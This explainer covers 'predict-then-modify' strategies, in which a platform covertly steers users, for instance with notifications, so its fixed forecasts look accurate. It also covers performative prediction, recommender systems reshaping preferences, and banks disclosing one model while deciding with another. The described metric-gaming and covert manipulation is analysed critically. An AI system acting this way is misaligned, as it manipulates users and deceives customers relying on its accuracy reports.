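# Predict-then-modify strategies on digital platforms

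## What is a predict-then-modify strategy?

A predict-then-modify strategy is a way for a digital platform to make its forecasts of human behaviour look accurate. The platform first fixes a forecast of what each person will do, then influences people to bring their behaviour closer to the forecast. Galit Shmueli of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan and Ali Tafti of the University of Illinois at Chicago named the strategy and described it mathematically. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) illustrates it with an invented story about drivers.

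Suppose a ride-sharing company predicts how much each driver will use its app while driving over the coming week, and offers these predictions to a car insurer as risk scores. The insurer wants proof before it pays, so the two firms agree to compare the scores with what the drivers did once the week is over. During the week, the company sends more notifications to drivers who are using the app less than predicted and fewer to those who are using it more. As a result, the drivers match their scores better than they otherwise would have, and the insurer concludes that the company is good at prediction. Some drivers have also spent more time looking at their phones on the road because the company sent them extra notifications to make its predictions come true. The article *Making Predictions Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* retells an earlier, darker version of this story, in which the app shows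 high-risk drivers adverts for beer towards the end of the working day.

The drivers in this story are *users*, people whose behaviour the platform predicts and can influence. The insurer is a *customer*, a business or public body that buys predictions or advertising from the platform. Someone with a Facebook account is a user here, even though she might call herself a customer of Facebook, and the shoe company that pays to advertise to her is the customer.

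The insurer is thinking of buying a *prediction product*, a forecast of user behaviour that a platform supplies to customers. A familiar example is the purchase probability in Google Analytics. Shmueli and Tafti note that it gives a business the likelihood that a recent visitor to its site or app will buy something in the next seven days.

*Behaviour modification* is any change to what users see or receive that is meant to alter what they do. The best-known kind is the nudge, which steers people without forbidding them anything. For example, an employer nudges staff to save by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out. On a platform, users can see a notification without knowing its purpose, and they cannot see some other changes at all, such as the removal of a post from their feed.

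*Prediction error* is the gap between what someone predicted and what happened. If a delivery app shows an arrival time of 19:30 and the food comes at 19:40, the error is ten minutes. The delivery firm can reduce such errors by improving its estimates, for instance by using better traffic data. It can also leave the estimate alone and pay the courier to go faster or slower so that the arrival matches it. If a courier waits nearby until 19:30, the error shrinks but the meal is no better. Shmueli and Tafti, who use deliveries as one of their examples, complain that statistics and machine learning work only on the estimate and treat the outcome as given.

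The last term is *reinforcement learning*, which means training a system by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) traces it to a draughts program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. The program had learned to beat Samuel from positive rewards for good play and negative rewards for bad play. A modern example is an app that tries sending notifications at different hours and settles on the hours that bring the most taps. In the driver story, the company could base the reward on how closely each driver's behaviour matches the earlier forecast. The system could then learn which notifications make the forecast come true, without anyone writing the rules.

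### Two ways a prediction can bring about its own outcome

The driver story differs from a more familiar effect, in which people learn of a prediction and react to it. That effect requires the forecaster to have an audience, but not to control what anyone sees. For example, an analyst recommends a share, investors read the recommendation and buy, and the price goes up. The person who reacts need not be the person the forecast is about. A doctor who sees a forecast that a patient is likely to do badly may change the treatment, and so change the result. Tim Hwang, then director of the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, described this effect in The Intercept's *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* (2018), saying that merely letting people know about predictions can influence the results.

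In Shmueli and Tafti's case, the user never learns of the score. The customer sees it but, during the trial, only waits to find out whether it was right. The platform steers the user toward the predicted behavior by changing what the user sees, without saying why. Publicity would tend to spoil the scheme, since a driver who knew her score might defy it and an insurer who knew about the notifications would stop trusting the accuracy figures. The platform needs control over some part of the user's surroundings and a reason to want small prediction errors.

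Shmueli and Tafti analyse only this covert case. They mention share tips and medical forecasts at the end, as "non-platform" versions that others might study with the same notation. Evidence about whether published forecasts move markets would not show whether any platform secretly steers its users towards a score.

### Where the idea came from

Shmueli and Tafti took the commercial setting from Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School who coined the phrase "prediction products". According to Zuboff (2019), Google at first used its search logs only to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, with investors pressing for revenue, it began using them to match adverts to people. Its paying customers were now firms that wanted to bet on what users would do next, and users supplied the data. Competition to make better predictions then pushed companies to collect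 more data, and later more varied and intimate data. Eventually, in her account, they concluded that the surest way to predict behaviour is "to intervene at its source and shape it". She calls the resulting methods economies of action.

Zuboff does cite cases of deliberate influence. For example, the chief data scientist of an unnamed drugstore chain described getting five per cent of people to do something they otherwise would not have done. But these companies changed behaviour in order to sell things, and she does not describe any of them recording a forecast for each person and then steering that person towards it. In her examples, the customer is also paying for the behaviour the platform predicts (a purchase, a visit to a shop). The driver story is different because an insurer does not want its high-risk drivers to be as risky as their scores predict.

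In April 2018 The Intercept reported on a confidential Facebook document describing "loyalty prediction", a service that identifies people likely to leave one brand for a competitor so that advertisers can reach them before they switch. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at the University of Maryland, told the reporter he worried about self-fulfilling prophecies, because "once they've made this prediction, they have a financial interest in making it true." Facebook denied using the software named in the document for marketing and said it had been open about using machine learning for adverts.

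This is the clearest early statement of the idea, though it fits the product poorly. A brand that pays for a warning about departing buyers wants to keep those buyers, so it wants the warning to turn out false. The Intercept's reporter seems to have noticed this, and added that Facebook would have to either make the predicted event happen or show that it had helped prevent it. (Shmueli and Tafti's footnote credits this addition to Pasquale, but the sentence is the reporter's own.) A platform has a financial interest in making a prediction true only when someone is paying, or deciding whether to pay, based on its accuracy, as in the trial week of the driver story.

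Shmueli and Tafti quote a similar point from the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's 2019 book *Team Human*, that a platform which makes users conform to their predicted path can boast of "both its predictive accuracy and its ability to induce behavior change". In the driver story, the platform only has to boast of its accuracy, and this works better if it doesn't disclose its influence on the drivers.

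Russell reached a similar claim through work on the control of AI systems. Social media companies typically design the algorithms that choose content to maximise clicks. In *Human Compatible*, also from 2019, Russell argued that such an algorithm can do better by changing a user's preferences than by just learning them, because it can make the user more predictable, and a predictable user is easier to supply with things to click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. He made the same argument in an interview quoted in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), where he tied it specifically to reinforcement learning. His December 2023 statement to the US Senate, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, lists the gradual reshaping of people into "more predictable consumers of content" among the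 extensively studied risks of existing systems.

That claim is stronger than the argument alone supports, because the argument only identifies an incentive. Whether today's systems can act on that incentive, and whether doing so works better than showing people what they already like, are empirical questions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-authored, makes a narrower claim, that systems trained to optimise over a long horizon have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The paper uses simulations to test a method for estimating such shifts.

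Russell's mechanism also differs from the driver story in its goal. His algorithm is rewarded for clicks, and making people predictable is a way to get more of them. Nobody makes a forecast in advance or sells accuracy. In Shmueli and Tafti's version, the goal is a small prediction error, and the platform makes its prediction before modifying the user's behaviour.

Shmueli put a first version of the paper online in August 2020, and the *International Journal of Forecasting* later published the joint article under the title given above, as Shmueli and Tafti (2023). The paper analyses a possible strategy and contains no data from any platform. It labels the driver scenario fictitious and states that its goal is "not to offer new evidence" but to supply a vocabulary and notation for studying such strategies. Its conclusion nevertheless calls the strategy "likely to occur", arguing that platforms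 have the incentive and the capability and increasingly automate their personalisation. This judgement is not based on any observed case. *Making Predictions Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* says that outsiders would not know of real examples, because the relevant systems are proprietary. If so, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

### How it differs from uplift modelling, gaming and attacks on a model

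Several established practices also combine prediction with interference. They differ from predict-then-modify strategies in what is changed, who changes it, or whether the prediction comes first.

| Practice | What changes | Who changes it | Where the prediction comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-modify | What users actually do | The platform that made the prediction | Before the change, and then stays fixed |
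| Uplift modelling (aiming adverts at people whom they will persuade) | What users actually do | The advertiser, or a platform on its behalf | After earlier interventions, whose results feed into it |
| Gaming a score | The information that goes into the prediction | The user | After the change |
| Adversarial attack | The training data, the model or its output | An attacker | Is itself the target |

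Gaming and adversarial attacks are both ways to change a prediction. A borrower who pays off a credit card just before a lender looks at the account is gaming the lender's score. Russell describes a standard attack in which someone alters a few pixels of a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image-recognition system puts it in whatever category the attacker wants, even though the object in the photograph is the same. In the driver story, the driving changes while the scores stay the same.

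An audit of the company's records would therefore find nothing false, because the log of app use accurately records what the drivers did. *Making Predictions Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* contrasts this with Cyril Burt, the British IQ researcher whose published correlations for twins stayed identical to three decimal places as he added new data. Changing people's behavior to fit a forecast is harder to classify than changing data to fit a result, which is fraud, and it is much harder to detect from the numbers.

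Uplift modelling is the most similar method, because there too a firm uses a prediction to change real behaviour. A shop might send a coupon to a random half of its mailing list, compare the two halves, and train a model to identify people who buy because of the coupon. It then sends later coupons only to such people. According to Shmueli and Tafti, the prediction follows an intervention in uplift modelling and precedes one in predict-then-modify. This test is slightly ambiguous, because the shop also makes a prediction before it sends the second batch of coupons. The content of the prediction distinguishes the two methods more clearly. The shop predicts what the coupon will do to a person, so its forecast already includes the intervention. The company in the driver story predicts what each driver will do, using a model trained on drivers it was not steering, and afterwards intervenes to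 close the gap between prediction and behaviour.

The shop wants extra sales, whether or not anyone's forecast comes true, so its coupons only push people towards buying. A platform that wanted its purchase forecasts to look accurate would also have reason to discourage people from buying if it had predicted that they wouldn't.

A predict-then-modify strategy need not involve dishonest intent. Shmueli and Tafti allow that malice, short-sightedness or error could lead a data science team to reward a system for outcomes close to earlier predictions. In each case, the drivers would get the same notifications and the insurer would see the same misleading accuracy figures.

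## Can publishing a prediction make it come true?

Publishing a prediction can make it come true, and under a mild condition at least one possible prediction will come true if published. Economists showed this in the 1950s. Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was hopeless, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so become wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) traces current machine learning research on predictions that influence their own outcomes back to this dispute.

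### A forecast that survives its own publication

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954) distinguished *private* predictions, which have no effect on events, from *public* ones, which can change them. Writing about prices, they asked when a public prediction would still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may lead voters to back the expected winner or the expected loser.

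Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast $p$ of a candidate's share of the vote, and the candidate then gets a share $R(p)$. Some voters like to back a winner, so a higher forecast brings in more votes. Let $R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$, and suppose the candidate would get 30% if nobody published a forecast. A forecast of 30% would then be correct if the pollster kept it private, but publishing it produces a vote of 35%. Publishing 35% instead would produce a vote of 37.5%. Each time the pollster corrects the forecast to match the last result, the gap between forecast and vote halves but doesn't close. A published forecast comes true when $p = 0.2 + 0.5p$, so if she publishes 40%, the candidate gets 40%.

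The result of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon is that such a number exists whenever $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The proof takes two steps. If the pollster publishes 0%, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and if she publishes 100%, it can't be higher. So the outcome starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it, and a continuous curve that does this has to meet the forecast somewhere in between. (Mathematicians call the meeting point a fixed point.)

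The theorem applies only if the result changes continuously with the published forecast. Suppose supporters stay at home if a poll puts their candidate above 50%, so that she gets 70% after any forecast up to 50% and 30% after any higher one. Then no published forecast can be right. Even when a fixed point exists, the pollster can't locate it from the theorem alone. She has to know how voters will react, and she can't run the same election several times to find out.

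In the first example, the pollster who publishes 40% predicts the result correctly, but she also moves the vote by ten points. Someone who checked only her accuracy could not tell that she had moved the vote, or by how much.

A response can also have several fixed points. People tend to join a new payment app if they expect others to join, and this can produce an S-shaped curve, where low forecasts put almost everyone off, high forecasts draw almost everyone in, and small differences between forecasts in the middle matter a lot. One such curve is $R(p) = 0.1 + 2.4p^2 - 1.6p^3$, where $p$ is the forecast share of a town that will join. It has fixed points at about 15%, 50% and 85%. The publisher of the forecast can announce either 15% or 85% and be right. A publisher who owns shares in the app has a reason to announce 85%, and comparing the forecast with the outcome later won't reveal that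 15% would also have been right. The middle fixed point is unstable. A forecast of 51% leads to 51.2%, and if the publisher keeps updating the forecast to match the latest outcome, the share who join rises to about 85%.

Traffic forecasts, by contrast, are *self-negating*, because publishing one pushes the outcome away from it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a crowd leaving a concert. A navigation app predicts that a side road will be the fastest way home, so many drivers take it and it fills up. The theorem still applies if the response is continuous, so some forecast of moderate congestion would send just enough drivers to the side road to come true. But if predicting more congestion always leads to less, only one forecast can come true, so the publisher can't choose between accurate forecasts that lead to different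 outcomes.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives medical examples of self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra follow-up care that keeps the patient well. The first model scores higher for accuracy, although the second did its patient more good. Rewarding forecasters for accuracy alone therefore favours self-fulfilling predictions.

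### When the forecaster is a model

The pollster publishes one number about a whole electorate, whereas a machine-learning model predicts an outcome for each person from that person's recorded traits, and people may react in ways that change the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended the theory to this case in *Performative Prediction* (2020), where they call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because saying it is apologising.

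Perdomo and colleagues assume that each model $\theta$ produces its own population $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, meaning the mix of traits and outcomes that appears once the model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed population instead. The link from model to population, called the *distribution map*, is central to their framework. It doesn't specify how the model changes the population. People might read their scores and react, a bank might charge more interest to those with poor scores, or a platform might quietly change what its users see. In the basic version, the population depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice gives the same population both times.

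The error that matters is then the error on the population the model itself creates, which they call the *performative risk*. There are two different senses in which a model can be good by this measure:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the population it has created. Retraining it on the new data just gives the same model back.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on its own population is lower than any other model's error on *its* own population.

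Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, which Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell as a loan. Half the applicants have a strong financial record ($x = +1$) and half a weak one ($x = -1$). The bank predicts a repayment probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, so $\theta$ measures how sharply it separates the two groups. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$. Here $\mu$ is the real difference between the groups, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback: a good score helps people to repay, perhaps through a lower interest rate, and a bad score makes it harder. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both set to 0.2, the figures are:

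| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted repayment, strong applicants | Actual repayment, strong applicants | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions match what happens, so three-quarters of the strong applicants repay, as it predicted. The optimal model has a smaller overall error, even though it overstates how reliable the strong applicants are and how unreliable the weak ones are. For example, it gives the weak applicants a 17% chance of repaying, but 23% of them do. This exaggeration pushes the two groups' repayment rates further apart, and people are easier to predict when their behaviour is closer to certain. In this example, making people more predictable reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds to it.

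Firms usually deal with changing data by retraining. In the loan example, $\theta$ goes from 0.20 to 0.24, then 0.248, and quickly settles at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model under three conditions. The population must not react too strongly to small changes in the model. The measure of error must change smoothly as the data change, and it must be strongly convex, roughly like a bowl with no flat stretch. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Firms take the latest data as given in each round, so retraining leads towards the stable model rather than the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the two lie close together under similar conditions, but Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite later work in which retraining ended up far from the optimum, or did not converge at all, when the population reacted in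 simple and realistic ways.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the incoming data never contradict it. A bank can check that its model is stable by collecting fresh data and seeing whether any other model would fit them better. Checking that a model is optimal is much harder, because the bank would have to know how people would have behaved under models it never used.

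### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw out a consequence of this framework that bears directly on what an accuracy figure is worth. Suppose a platform currently uses model $\phi$ and is thinking of replacing it with model $\theta$. The error of the new model after the switch splits into two parts:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

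The first part is the new model's error on people as they are now. A platform reduces it by *learning*, or fitting its model to them better. The second part is the change in error caused by people changing once the new model is in use. A platform reduces it by *steering* people to where the model predicts them well. The equation is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, because it adds and subtracts the same term, but it is still useful because it separates two very different ways to reduce error.

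If a bank switches from the stable model in the table to the optimal one, its error on the current applicants rises from 0.188 to 0.194. A bank that considered only learning would therefore keep the stable model. But the switch also changes the applicants, which lowers the error by 0.011, to 0.183. The whole improvement over the stable model therefore comes from steering.

For this reason, low error after deployment does not show that a model had learned about people. A customer who compares forecasts with outcomes can't tell how much of the accuracy came from influencing people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If the site had picked the video at random, and a prominent position were enough to get it watched, the forecast would still do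 well even though the site had no information about the visitor.

In principle, a platform can separate the two parts by measuring the new model's error on existing data before the switch, measuring it again afterwards, and subtracting one from the other. The difference is the steering part only if nothing else changed in the meantime, and in practice something usually has. The size of the steering part depends on the platform's performative power, which is the largest average change in users' data that the platform can cause through a given set of actions.

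### Do people move towards a prediction they can see?

All of this assumes that people react to predictions. The best experimental evidence comes from recommender systems, which often show people the star rating they are expected to give a film or programme before they rate it. The site can use the same ratings to measure how accurate its predictions were.

In an early test in 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. People who saw no prediction gave much the same rating as the first time. Others saw a "predicted" rating that was really their own earlier rating moved up or down by one point, and they tended to rate higher or lower to match. Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, so a site that skewed them too far would probably lose its users' trust.

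These people were recalling films they had seen long before, and people with vague memories may be easy to influence. In October 2011, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues reported three laboratory experiments in which people rated something they had just seen or read (*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*).

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from one to five stars. Before watching, some saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, supposedly tailored to them. Those shown 4.5 stars gave the episode 3.48 on average, and those shown 1.5 stars gave it 2.78. A control group that saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The difference between the high-prediction and low-prediction groups' ratings was 0.71 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium to large.

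The effect was the same whether the number appeared before or after the episode. A number shown afterwards can't have changed how much anyone enjoyed the episode, so the effect probably arises when people choose their rating. This hardly matters for the site's accuracy figure, because the site compares its forecasts with ratings and has no record of enjoyment.

The second experiment used real predictions. A standard recommendation algorithm forecast how 197 people would rate programmes they had not seen. The researchers showed them the true forecast, the forecast plus 1.5 stars, the forecast minus 1.5 stars, or nothing. On average, people rated programmes 0.40 stars above the true forecast after seeing the raised number and 0.12 below it after seeing the lowered one. The gap between the two was 0.53 standard deviations. People who saw the true forecast rated 0.13 stars above it, almost the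 same as the 0.14 for people who saw nothing.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes shown with predicted ratings that the researchers had raised or lowered by half a star, one star or one and a half stars. The effect was roughly linear, with ratings rising by about 0.35 stars for every star added to the prediction. For individual participants, the correlation between the shift in the prediction and the shift in the rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. The later journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), also describes the effect as continuous and linear.

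A slope of 0.35 means that the skewed predictions moved ratings about a third of the way toward the displayed number, so they did not come true. When the researchers added 1.5 stars to a forecast, people rated the joke about half a star above the original forecast, which left the displayed number about a star too high. In the 1954 theorem's terms, a straight line with a slope below 1 has only one fixed point, meaning one forecast that would come true if published. A site facing this kind of response can shift people's ratings, but it can't choose among several forecasts that would each come true.

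Displaying an honest forecast also did little to make it more accurate. If people moved 35% of the way from their own opinion to the number shown, the spread of ratings around the forecast should have been about 35% smaller when it was visible. In the television experiment, the standard deviation was 0.96 with the true forecast displayed and 0.94 without it. In the joke experiment, it was 0.97 with the forecast and 1.07 without, but that comparison is less reliable because the jokes without a prediction always came last. This suggests that people shifted their ratings up or down in response to the number without closing much of the gap between it and their own opinion.

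Trust in the system seems to matter too. Some people in the first experiment read that the recommender was "in its early stages of development" and that its prediction was tentative. Among them, the high and low groups differed by only 0.25 stars, which was not statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, and the 2013 article repeats this. The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because each group had about thirty people and the difference between a 0.70-star effect and a 0.25-star effect could be chance. Adomavicius and colleagues also report the weaker effect as 0.16 standard deviations, but their averages give about 0.27.

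Later work by the same group looked for ways to reduce the distortion. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting ratings afterwards works badly, probably because the effect varies widely between users and items, and that some screen designs reduce the effect better than others. *Understanding effects of personalized vs aggregate ratings* (2016) compared a personal prediction with the average rating from other users. Showing both had no larger effect than showing one, and the personal prediction tended to have more influence. The 2016 results suggest that a ranked list of recommendations might avoid much of the bias. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues studied different rating displays.

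All three of the 2011 experiments measured what paid volunteers said they thought of a programme or a joke, not purchases, driving or loan repayments. A displayed prediction may well have a smaller effect on those behaviours, because they are harder to change than a star rating.

### Showing people one model and using another

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues drop the assumption so far that people react to the same prediction the institution relies on. In their framework, an institution discloses one model, $\theta_D$, which people adapt to, and makes its decisions with a second model, $\theta_M$, which it keeps to itself. For example, a bank might offer a website where people enter their finances and get an instant credit score, then use another formula to decide on loans. An airline might advertise one price on a comparison site and charge another on its own site.

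The institution can't lose by having this option, because it could always disclose its real model. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the measure of error, the institution strictly gains whenever the performatively optimal model is not also stable. With a single model, the bank in the table had to compromise between exaggerating to make applicants more predictable and predicting them correctly, but with two models it can do both.

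In their version of the loan example, the best disclosed model separates the two groups as sharply as the rules allow, with $\theta_D = 1$. Taken literally, this means the bank tells strong applicants they have a 150% chance of repaying. If forecasts must stay between 0% and 100%, the bank tells strong applicants they are certain to repay and weak ones they are certain to default. Repayment then rises to 80% among strong applicants and falls to 20% among weak ones. The secret model predicts exactly these rates, and the average squared error drops to 0.160, from 0.183 with the best single model. Without any feedback, 30% of the weak applicants would have repaid, but a third of those now default because the bank gave them a false forecast.

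Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues used two simulations to test whether the fear of getting caught would keep institutions honest. They represented this fear as a *deception cost*, a penalty that grows with the distance between the two models. The first simulation had an airline-style company setting prices for 100 products, and the second used a public dataset of loan applicants. Without the penalty, using two models brought in more revenue in the first simulation and gave more accurate predictions in the second. A heavy enough penalty removed the advantage, but an institution that sets its own penalty has little reason to make it heavy. At penalty levels that still gave the institution acceptable results, the gap between the two models remained large. The researchers conclude that self-restraint will not protect people and that regulation must.

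The proof shows that, given its assumptions, such deception would benefit the deceiver, and the simulations show how it could work. Neither is evidence that any bank or airline does it. The researchers wrote the rules for how people respond, and their simulated applicants never share information or notice over time that the published score has little to do with who gets a loan. Real applicants might notice the deception, as Cosley's film raters did.

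Applicants can't see the secret model, but they know they are reacting to a score, and the scheme works only if they see and believe that score. The ride-sharing company that steers its drivers with notifications doesn't need to publish any score, true or false.

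## How can a platform push behaviour towards a prediction it has already made?

Once a platform has fixed its forecasts, it can reduce their errors only by steering people towards the predicted behaviour, because learning more about people no longer changes the forecasts. The ride-sharing company has a week to do this between making its forecasts and comparing them with what the drivers did. Shmueli and Tafti split the process into four steps and derive a formula for the error that remains at the end.

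### The four steps

Before the trial, the company and the insurer have to agree on a measure of risk, which here is app use while driving. The company also needs a way to raise or lower that use. It can vary the number, type and delivery of its notifications.

1. *Train.* The company takes a model that it trained earlier on its own data, or quickly retrains one on the drivers who interest the insurer, such as those in one region.
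2. *Predict.* It picks a showcase sample, the group of drivers on whom it will demonstrate its accuracy, and forecasts each driver's app use a week ahead. It can give these forecasts to the insurer immediately.
3. *Modify.* During the week, it keeps comparing each driver's app use with the forecast and adjusts the notifications to close the gap.
4. *Evaluate.* At the end of the week, it records each driver's app use, compares it with the forecast, and reports a summary figure to the insurer, such as the average squared error.

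The insurer then decides whether to buy. If it does, the company sells it scores for other drivers, perhaps on an ongoing basis.

An honest seller would also train, predict and evaluate, so only the third step, modifying behaviour, is unusual. Giving the insurer the forecasts in advance stops the company from rewriting them after the event, but the company loses nothing by agreeing to this because it never planned to change a forecast. It changes the drivers' behaviour to match the forecasts instead, so the insurer would need to know what the company did to the drivers during the week.

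### Writing the intervention down

Ordinary statistical notation has no symbol for the third step, so Shmueli and Tafti borrow the *do-operator* from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It marks a quantity that someone has deliberately set rather than just observed.

Suppose the company's records show that drivers who get twenty notifications a day use the app more than drivers who get five. The notifications may cause the extra use, or the app may send more notifications to people who already use it heavily. If $B$ is the number of notifications and $y$ is app use, then $E[y \mid B=20]$ is the average use among drivers who got twenty, and $E[y \mid do(B=20)]$ is what the average use would be if the company sent every driver twenty. A company planning to change behaviour needs the second number, but it may only be able to calculate the first from its records.

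In the driver story, the company doesn't send everyone the same number of notifications. It follows a rule, which Shmueli and Tafti write as

$$B = h(\hat y, x) + v$$

Here $\hat y$ is the forecast for a driver, $x$ is what the company has recorded about that driver, and $v$ is accidental variation (such as a driver opening the app at an unusual hour). A fuller version of the rule also uses the driver's current behaviour. Because the forecast is one of the inputs, two drivers with the same habits but different forecasts can get different treatment.

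Shmueli and Tafti point out that it would be wrong to write $do(y)$, because the company can't set behaviour directly. It sends notifications that affect what a driver thinks or feels, which in turn affects whether the driver picks up the phone. They write the resulting behaviour as $\tilde y$, to distinguish it from $y$, the behaviour that would have occurred without the intervention.

### The error without any pushing

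Drivers with the same recorded traits $x$ form a driver type. If the company does not try to change their behaviour, their app use averages $f$, and each driver's use differs from that average by an amount $\varepsilon$, called the *noise*. The noise averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$ (the average of its square).

The model's prediction for this type, $\hat f$, depends partly on which past drivers were in the training data. If the company trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of past drivers, the predictions would scatter around an average, $E[\hat f]$. The *bias* is the true average minus this average prediction, so a model that tends to predict too high has a negative bias. The *model variance* is the average squared distance between the predictions and their average.

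The error for one driver is then the sum of three parts:

$$y - \hat f = \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f - E[\hat f])}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(E[\hat f] - \hat f)}_{\text{luck of the training sample}}$$

To get the expected prediction error, square this and take the average. Squaring gives three squares and three cross-products, and the cross-products all average zero. The noise averages zero whatever the model predicts, and the luck of the training sample averages zero by definition, while the bias is a constant. The squares remain:

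$$\text{EPE} = \sigma^2 + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)$$

This is a standard result in statistics. More training data reduces the model variance, and a more flexible model can reduce the bias. But no model that uses only these recorded traits can reduce the noise, so even a perfect one would have an error of $\sigma^2$.

### The error with pushing

Now suppose the company intervenes. The drivers' average becomes $f_{do}$, and the noise becomes $\tilde\varepsilon$, with variance $\tilde\sigma^2$. The difference $f_{do} - f$ is the *average push*, the mean change in behaviour that the modification causes in this driver type. (Its technical name is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE.) The error for one driver now has four parts:

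$$\tilde y - \hat f = \tilde\varepsilon + \underbrace{(f_{do} - f)}_{\text{average push}} + \underbrace{(f - E[\hat f])}_{\text{bias}} + (E[\hat f] - \hat f)$$

Shmueli and Tafti treat the average push and the bias as constants, so the two stay together inside one square:

$$\widetilde{\text{EPE}} = \tilde\sigma^2 + (\text{Average push} + \text{Bias})^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)$$

The company has two new ways to reduce its error. It can push drivers' average behaviour in the direction that cancels the bias, and it can make drivers of the same type behave more alike, which reduces the noise. An honest forecaster can correct a bias by improving the model, but has no equivalent way to reduce the noise.

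Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the change in error:

$$\widetilde{\text{EPE}} - \text{EPE} = (\tilde\sigma^2 - \sigma^2) + \text{Average push}^2 + 2 \times \text{Average push} \times \text{Bias}$$

If the noise stays the same, a push against the bias lowers the error as long as it is less than twice as large as the bias. The error is lowest when the push is exactly as large as the bias. A push of twice that size leaves the drivers as far from the forecast as they started, on the other side, and anything larger makes the forecast look worse than if the company had done nothing.

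Suppose drivers of one type use their phones 20 times an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the company's model has predicted 30. The prediction is already fixed, so the model variance is zero, and the bias is −10.

| What the company does | Average phone use per hour | Standard deviation | Noise + (push + bias)² | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 5 | 25 + 100 | 125 |
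| Pushes use up by 10 | 30 | 5 | 25 + 0 | 25 |
| Pushes use up by 10 and makes drivers more alike | 30 | 3 | 9 + 0 | 9 |
| Pushes use up by 25 | 45 | 5 | 25 + 225 | 250 |

A company with a perfect model would have predicted 20 and had an error of 25. A company whose forecast was 50% too high can report the same error by making the drivers use their phones 50% more while driving, and a lower one if it also reduces the noise.

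Shmueli and Tafti doubt that anyone could work out the unmodified error from the modified one. The platform can estimate the average push, but other parts of the formula are difficult or impossible to estimate. They advise customers who want to know the unmodified error to ask for the estimate made when the model was tested, before any pushing began.

### Shifting the average and reducing the spread

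The company can raise the average by sending everyone more notifications. To reduce the spread as well, it has to treat drivers of the same type differently, prompting only those below 30. Another method is to give everyone the same reference point. Shmueli and Tafti suggest that a site could show users what their friends donated, choosing friends whose gifts were close to the amount it had predicted for the user. This might bring both smaller and larger gifts closer to the predicted amount.

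A push can also increase the spread. Suppose half the drivers ignore the notifications and stay at 20, while the other half respond strongly and rise to 40. The average is now 30, as predicted, but nearly everyone is about ten away from it. The variance has risen from 25 to 125, so the error is 125, the same as if the company had done nothing. The company therefore benefits from choosing different notifications for different people, even when its forecast is the same for everyone.

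### How the quality of the model changes the strategy

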